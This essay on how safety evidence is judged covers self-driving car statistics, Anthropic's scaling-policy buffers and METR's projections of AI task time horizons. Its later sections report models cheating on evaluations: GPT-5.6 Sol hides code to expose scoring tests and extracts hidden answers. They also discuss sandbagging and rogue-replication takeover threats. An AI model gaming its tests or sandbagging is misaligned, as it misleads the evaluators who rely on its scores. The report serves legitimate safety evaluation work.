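That is a quarter of RAND's figure. Engineers who started out only 10% confident would need 476 million miles. The saving depends entirely on a very strong initial belief about the car. Waymo's record of one-twentieth as many serious crashes as human drivers would not be enough to support that belief.

An update also raises the question of whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass.

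| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. If the engineers are 80% confident that it is, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This is because they had strong evidence about the old version but have only a belief that the new one is probably no worse. Driving the old version further can't remove that doubt, since even excellent results wouldn't show that the new version matches it.

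The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a car that had driven safely in winter and would now drive in summer. Even though the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones.

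During tests, human supervisors usually take over less often as a self-driving system matures. Zhao and colleagues reject this trend as proof of safety, because the latest update could have made the system worse and nobody would know until the next failure. Supervisors may also intervene less because they have come to trust the car. Better evidence would come from testing the update itself, for example in simulation or by repeating situations that earlier versions handled well.

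Waymo says it assesses every new version against set criteria, but some faults get through. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported more violations after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem.

### What regulators ask for, and how Cruise lost its permits

No American regulator requires 275 million test miles before release. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The company itself certifies, from its own tests, that its vehicles are safe to deploy. Draft rules published in 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles before an ordinary car could move to the next stage. Driving that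 far without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, so the tests could catch common faults but not rare ones.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve self-driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. IIHS concluded that the federal monitoring system could not keep track of a large expansion, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

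Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation for self-driving cars. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, and harder to measure for the same reason that Waymo can't compare its cars with sober, attentive people. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the government judges the evidence.

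All these regulators depend on what companies tell them. In April 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. That was too few miles to compare rates of serious-injury crashes, since human drivers in San Francisco would be expected to have about 0.4 of them over the same distance. That August, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

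On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later estimated that a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without drivers, so at those rates the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%.

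The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. It also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

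The crash by itself gave the DMV a reason to re-examine Cruise's software. The missing information also cast doubt on the company's earlier safety figures, because they came from the same source and outsiders could not easily check them. IIHS later identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but it had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

### Release early or wait?

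Supporters of early release argue that every year of delay means more deaths in crashes caused by human drivers. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) provides a model for comparing small short-term risks with larger gains later. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026), the head of an American road safety association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

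RAND's finding assumes that the cars are already a little safer when they are released, which nobody has shown for a new car. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on self-driving car safety, also objects to relying on average crash rates. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions, and adds that people also care about negligent driving and about risk being shifted from one group to another. For example, a fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians. Waymo's record so far shows no sign of this, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. But Waymo's school bus violations would hardly have affected its crash rate.

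Only large-scale driving can produce the missing evidence about deaths. If driverless cars did 1% of American driving, they would cover RAND's 11 billion miles in less than five months. By then, they would have prevented about 25 deaths if they were 20% safer than human drivers, or added about 25 if they were 20% more dangerous. A smaller fleet would take longer to cover the same distance, giving the company and its regulator time to see a rise in injuries and stop before many people died.

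Waymo's results are a good reason to let it keep driving on the streets where it collected them, but a much weaker reason to approve driving in snow or to approve a competitor that does not publish its mileage. A middle approach would be to expand in stages, report all crashes and miles at each stage, and treat a major software update as a new stage until it has its own record.

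## Capability thresholds, safety buffers and the release of Claude Opus 4

Company safety policies tie stronger safeguards to capability thresholds because a model can reach these in testing, before it has harmed anyone. A self-driving car company can put a few cars on the road and count crashes before it adds more, but a developer worried about biological weapons can't wait to count attacks, because even one would be too many.

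Models keep improving between tests, so a policy also has to cover models that nobody has fully tested. A developer can run every test on every model before release, which is slow and expensive. Or it can test one model and leave a safety buffer, a deliberate gap between the capability level that counts as a warning and the level thought dangerous. If the gap is wide enough, later models should still be safe at the next test.

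### When a new model needed full testing

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in force from October 2024 to February 2026. Its last revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

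Anthropic first ran a quick check on each new model, to see whether it was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's scores on automated tests had improved by the equivalent of four times as much effective compute. This measure expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it, so better algorithms count as well as more chips.
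- Six months had passed, during which Anthropic and others had found better ways to fine-tune and prompt models. Anthropic used the calendar here because it had no way to measure these gains.

If a model met neither condition, it needed no further testing. Anthropic could therefore rely on one model's test results to release a successor with almost four times the effective compute.

As part of full testing, staff informally forecast how much widely available prompting and fine-tuning techniques would improve, and how well the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests. Anthropic described both as open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

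The first version of the policy, from 2023, had set a buffer of six times the effective compute. Version 2 dropped the number because Anthropic considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It required only a convincing case that the model was "sufficiently" far below the threshold. If a model was only just below, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic also admitted that in the policy's first year its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities grew smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

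Dropping the sixfold buffer was honest, since nobody could justify the number. But the fourfold testing interval had made sense because it was smaller than that buffer, and now there was no stated buffer to compare it with.

### How a buffer runs out

To see how the interval and the buffer interact, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Evaluators apply the old sixfold buffer and set their warning threshold at 100 units. They then test a model at 99 units, which does not trigger the warning.

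For the rate of progress, the example uses Anthropic's own rough estimates for 2018 to 2024. Each year, developers used 4.2 times as much computing power for training, and better algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8. Together these make 11.8. Improvements after training, such as better prompting, were worth another factor of 3, for a total of about 35. After *t* years, the newest model is therefore at

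99 × 35^*t*

| Time since the last full test | Level of the newest model | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | Full test, no alarm |
| 3 months | 241 | None due |
| 6 months | 586 | Full test begins |
| 7 months | 788 | Full test ends |

The six-month limit applies first, because training alone, at 11.8 a year, takes nearly seven months to reach a factor of four. To find when the newest model becomes dangerous, set the level equal to 600:

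*t* = ln(600/99) / ln 35 ≈ 0.507 years

That is about 185 days, only two or three days after the new test begins. Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for testing and the decision that followed, so the company would learn of the danger several weeks late.

If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would run out before any test was due, because the newest model would become dangerous after about 92 days and the fourfold condition would not require a test until about day 103. Such a speedup is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That figure is not on the same scale as the 35-fold estimate, but a buffer chosen for the old pace would have become too small.

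Poor elicitation has a similar effect. If evaluators fail to bring out the model's full ability and measure 99 when its true level is 198, the danger arrives after less than four months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

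The dangerous error in all these cases is to overestimate the distance to the threshold, because the company then unknowingly releases a model with safeguards that are too weak. If it underestimates the distance, it pays for safeguards before it needs them and may turn away some legitimate users. A forecast for this purpose should therefore be deliberately pessimistic. A median estimate of future progress will be too low about half the time, which is acceptable for planning a budget but not for setting a safety buffer.

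The example also assumes that danger grows smoothly with effective compute. If a model gains a crucial skill suddenly, tests run below the threshold may give no warning.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

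The evidence in the model's system card included tests of biological knowledge and a small controlled trial. Participants in the trial had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, an increase by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

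The measured result was below the limit of 2.8, so the model passed. But an average of 70% for the assisted group, instead of 63%, would have reached the limit, and a small trial can't reliably distinguish the two. The trial was also a proxy for the threshold, which concerned what someone could achieve with funding and up to a year of work, compared with what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. Writing a plan is much easier than laboratory work, so the trial may have exaggerated the model's usefulness, but two days gave participants little time to learn to use it well.

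Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. If the policy had instead required proof of danger before Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, a factor of 2.53 would have left Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic had expected a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

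Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model needed them. It also had to show that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, and for that it relied on the usual method of ruling out the capabilities that would require them. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect eight days before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) repeats the explanation that an amateur weapon-maker is more likely to get help by tricking the public model than from a stolen copy. That is plausible, but Anthropic was both setting the standard and deciding whether it had met it.

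Even so, the precaution was a good decision, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had built the safeguards in advance, including classifiers (separate AI models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), and later judged that the burden they imposed had been manageable. An unnecessary precaution would have done far less harm than the safeguards were meant to prevent.

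### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to it, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI relies less on a buffer between models and more on testing the model it is about to release, which works only if the tested version is close enough to the final one. OpenAI tested an early version of o1 that did worse on some tests than o1-preview, which it had already released. In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like Anthropic's when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks online, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

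Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and its evaluators create an explicit buffer by setting an alert threshold below each one. Under the first version, from 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind thought that a revised model might reach that level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The buffer worked as it should, because the alert led the company to act while there was still time, though outsiders could not check whether the gap between the two thresholds was wide enough.

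### From pass or fail to an overall judgement

Less than a year after the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave up the system it had used to make that decision. Anthropic (2026) explained, when it announced version 3 of its policy, that fixed capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity" because its models now passed most of the quick tests, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large trial with real laboratory work, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end, so even a clear result would have to be extrapolated to the newer models.

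Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But a company has a much weaker case for action when it says it can't rule out a danger than when it has found one.

Precaution would also have been harder at higher levels. Anthropic could apply ASL-3 safeguards when in doubt because it could build them. For higher levels, it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Under version 2, if Anthropic had been unsure whether a model had reached the next threshold, it might have had to adopt safeguards that nobody knew how to build, or stop. As GovAI explains, this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Version 2 did allow Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

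Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections but stopped listing specific safeguards for more capable models, an approach Anthropic now considered too rigid. It recommended that all developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and committed Anthropic to regular risk reports on its models as a whole. Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, because it believed that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses.

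Ambiguity was also a problem in assessing AI research capabilities. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

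GovAI's analysts at first viewed the change rather negatively, mainly because they thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

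Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the effective compute checkpoints are gone and that the policy requires nothing to be done before a release. Anthropic promises a strong argument but judges for itself whether the argument is strong, and he expects that a company can always convince itself when enough depends on it. In an earlier post on the same policy, he credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but says it broke promises people had relied on.

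Mowshowitz does accept one point in favour of the new reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that the writers of a risk report have less reason to soften their conclusions because no finding automatically blocks a release. This is a benefit, and the incentive that GovAI describes suggests that the old system needed it. However, a candid report protects people only if someone acts on it. Version 3 leaves the consequence of an inconclusive test to the judgement of the people who approve the report, whereas version 2 set a definite one, as the release of Claude Opus 4 showed.

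### Forecasts in the current policy

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in use in mid-November. Mowshowitz counts a new model about every two months, more often than risk reports appear. To cover the gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The timing rules do not define "significantly" numerically, whereas version 2 used the factor of four.

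Risk reports must include plans for monitoring future risks, but they need not include forecasts of how well later models will perform. Forecasts still have an explicit role in the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that it could plausibly attribute largely to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic must compare the new rate with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

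Version 2.2 had a similar clause, for an increase that Anthropic had "observed or projected". Such clauses favour caution because a forecast can establish that the company has reached a threshold before any model has demonstrated it. The informal forecasts in version 2's full tests, by contrast, helped to decide whether a model would stay below a threshold until the next test.

Anthropic used the clause in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Acting on an expectation is reasonable here because by the time test scores reveal faster progress, the research behind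 it is already complete. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions also prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models. Anthropic argues that such details could help other developers go faster. The practical effect of the determination is also unclear. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but Anthropic did not base its determination on what it had observed from current models. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

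Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. This gives evaluators time to run automated tests and compare the model with older ones before it can speed up work on its successor, but not to run a long laboratory trial of the kind that left Anthropic uncertain about biology.

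## METR's projection of how fast OpenAI's models would improve

Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer because nobody could say how large such a buffer should be. The right size depends mainly on how fast models improve, and the nonprofit evaluator METR has the best-known method for measuring that. In November 2025, METR used this method to argue that OpenAI could develop its models for another six months with little risk of losing control of them. METR published the assumptions behind its argument, and the six months have passed, so outsiders can compare the projection with what happened.

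### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The model usually works several times faster.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only an estimate. An AI agent attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

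*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its *h* was 162 minutes, and it had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.82. The curve then implies that the model would succeed on 95% of five-minute tasks, 29% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

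A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though recent models suggested a doubling time of four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of these horizons, including about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for the December 2024 model o1. METR extrapolates with an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

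### The test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR wanted to rule out two developments that it thinks would make an AI takeover much more plausible. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. Either could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so METR was less interested in this model than in what OpenAI might build next.

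METR had made a similar assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025. It concluded that further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This was circular, because the conclusion was reassuring only if the next models were not much better. METR recognised the problem and switched to a fixed period of six months.

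Over two weeks in November 2025, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR called this on trend. The result was consistent with the time horizon doubling every four months or every seven.

METR then looked for ways it might have badly underestimated the model. It had scored 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting these as successes would raise the time horizon by about 40%, to about 3 hours 48 minutes, even though they made up fewer than 4% of the runs. Removing seven faulty tasks would raise it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and doing both would raise it to 5 hours 15 minutes. Running the model in OpenAI's own Codex software instead of METR's standard setup lowered the time horizon to less than an hour.

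METR also searched 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It found none, but it expected the model to recognise the tasks as tests fairly easily and said its evidence about sandbagging was weak.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes

The projection took three steps:

1. METR used a bootstrap, a way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same data. Each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models.
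2. In each sample, METR projected growth forward as if OpenAI had already reached this level 60 days earlier, since the company might have been using an equally capable model internally. This added two months of growth.
3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its final upper bound.

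The central case shows how much room this left. From November to April is five months, and the 60 days make it seven. Starting at 2.7 hours, a doubling time of seven months gives

2.7 × 2^(7/7) = 5.4 hours

and a doubling time of four months gives

2.7 × 2^(7/4) ≈ 9.1 hours

Less favourable starting points use up more of the margin:

| Time horizon in November 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
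|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min, METR's estimate | 5.4 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 5 h 15 min, cheating counted and faulty tasks removed | 10.5 hours | 17.7 hours |
| 5 h 50 min, top of the interval | 11.7 hours | 19.6 hours |

The 20-hour bound was therefore just high enough to cover growth from the highest plausible starting point at the faster of the two familiar rates. To reach 20 hours from METR's central estimate, the time horizon would have had to double every two and a half months.

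This margin covers errors in measurement and in estimating past growth, but not a trend break, which is a departure from past progress large enough to invalidate the projection. METR said it could not rule out such a break, for instance after an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It also noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. A 97.5th percentile therefore does not mean a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below the line.

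If METR's worst case, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, had come true, METR would also have had trouble recognising it, because it would have been close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR calculated a score for an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's time horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

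### Why METR thought 20 hours was safe

METR never said how long a time horizon would be dangerous, only that 20 hours was too short to be. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled programmer longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR had very few tasks of this length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tried two, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, and failed all five attempts at each.

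METR argues against a tenfold speedup partly because engineers would have to check the AI's code. If checking takes a tenth as long as writing the code by hand, an engineer can't become more than ten times as fast, even if the AI works instantly. METR thinks checking takes longer than this in at least some areas, so a tenfold speedup would require almost full automation with very little oversight. Agents that fail at a fifth of day-long tasks are not reliable enough for that. Rogue replication would also require great reliability, since the AI would have to avoid the police and fraud investigators.

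METR added that agents do worse in real work than on its tasks. Models that could solve many hour-long programming problems also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

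These are good reasons to think that agents at the November 2025 level were not dangerous. They are weaker as a forecast because they depend on the gap between tests and real work persisting for six more months. METR relied on its judgement and its experience with less capable models, rather than a calculation, to relate 20 hours to either danger.

### What OpenAI vouched for

METR could not check everything its argument depended on, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions, called an assurance checklist. It had first used one for GPT-5, and reported that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published each key assumption beside a summary of OpenAI's answer:

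| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information or make the test results misleading. | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. No training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. |
| The model was probably not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering with tests. | The capabilities METR measured fit the trend in effective training compute. OpenAI saw no particular reason to think that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. |
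| METR's results agreed with the evidence OpenAI had. | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results. It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI. | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and let it perform security-critical functions only with some human oversight. |
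| The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable. | OpenAI shared confidential information about them. |

METR stated that it had not independently verified these answers and had assumed that they were true.

The checklist is still useful. An evaluator that works through a company's programming interface can't know whether staff have a tool that makes the model far more capable. Asking takes little effort, and METR had answers to its most critical questions within five days. A company that answers falsely has also misled a specific organisation on a specific point, which is more serious than saying nothing. METR also relied on OpenAI to volunteer information. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and METR collected new results. An outsider would have had little chance of finding that bug alone.

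However, an honest employee who had not looked into the matter could have given most of the answers, because they use phrases such as "known" and "no particular reason". In METR's table, the assurance about monitoring names GPT-5 instead of the new model, perhaps because METR reused wording from its earlier report. The last row gives readers nothing to examine. Barnett and Thiergart had asked for assumptions with a justification for each, reviewed by outside experts. METR's table states the assumptions clearly but relies mostly on OpenAI's word to justify them.

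None of the published assurances covers a break in the trend. The six-month forecast depended critically on the assumption that the trend would continue, and OpenAI knew its own plans for computing power better than anyone else did. METR said it hoped to use developers' plans in future assessments and to set up ways of catching trend breaks early.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and said it had not changed any conclusions in response. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) nevertheless proposes extending this approach to regular assessments of whole companies, based partly on extrapolation and on information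 requested from developers.

### What happened by April 2026

METR's later estimates for OpenAI's models stayed below the worst case. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a time horizon of about six hours, according to Lee's comparison. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from a weaker source, Smith's AI-generated news report *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

| Model | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
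|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours | |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if exploiting the test code counts as success | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Under METR's usual scoring, both OpenAI models were near 5.4 hours, the slower of the two central cases. Even the generous figure for GPT-5.4 was slightly below 13 hours 25 minutes.

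This is only a partial check, because the projection concerned the best model inside OpenAI, whether or not the public could use it. METR also had no estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, when it updated its chart that May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, provides better evidence for METR's broader conclusion. It estimates that in March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that take four to eight. Both rates are far below the almost full automation that a tenfold speedup would need.

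Anthropic's models improved faster. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was close to the level METR had given as OpenAI's worst case for April. In May, METR published an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was above that level. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so these results don't refute it. But the danger METR had in mind does not depend on which company builds the model, and if METR had applied the same worst case to the whole industry, it would probably have been too low.

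Other forecasters also underestimated progress around this time. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

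It is hard to say whether this was a trend break, because METR's estimate of the trend changed when it changed its tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A forecast starting from 2 hours 42 minutes reaches 10.5 hours by April if the doubling time is 109 days, and about 14 hours if it is 89. Changing the tasks was therefore enough to raise a central forecast above the worst case that METR had published two months earlier.

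A real change of pace can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's speedup began around the time of METR's projection for OpenAI, but METR did not report it until about a year later, in November 2026.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

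A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks that each take a person 16 hours. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

*h* = *t* × (*P*/(1 − *P*))^(1/β)

With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's β of 0.82, solving two of the five tasks implies a time horizon of about 10 hours, and solving three implies about 26 hours. In practice, METR fits the curve to all its tasks, so a single result has less influence, but the longest tasks still matter most for the strongest models.

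In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

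| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | |

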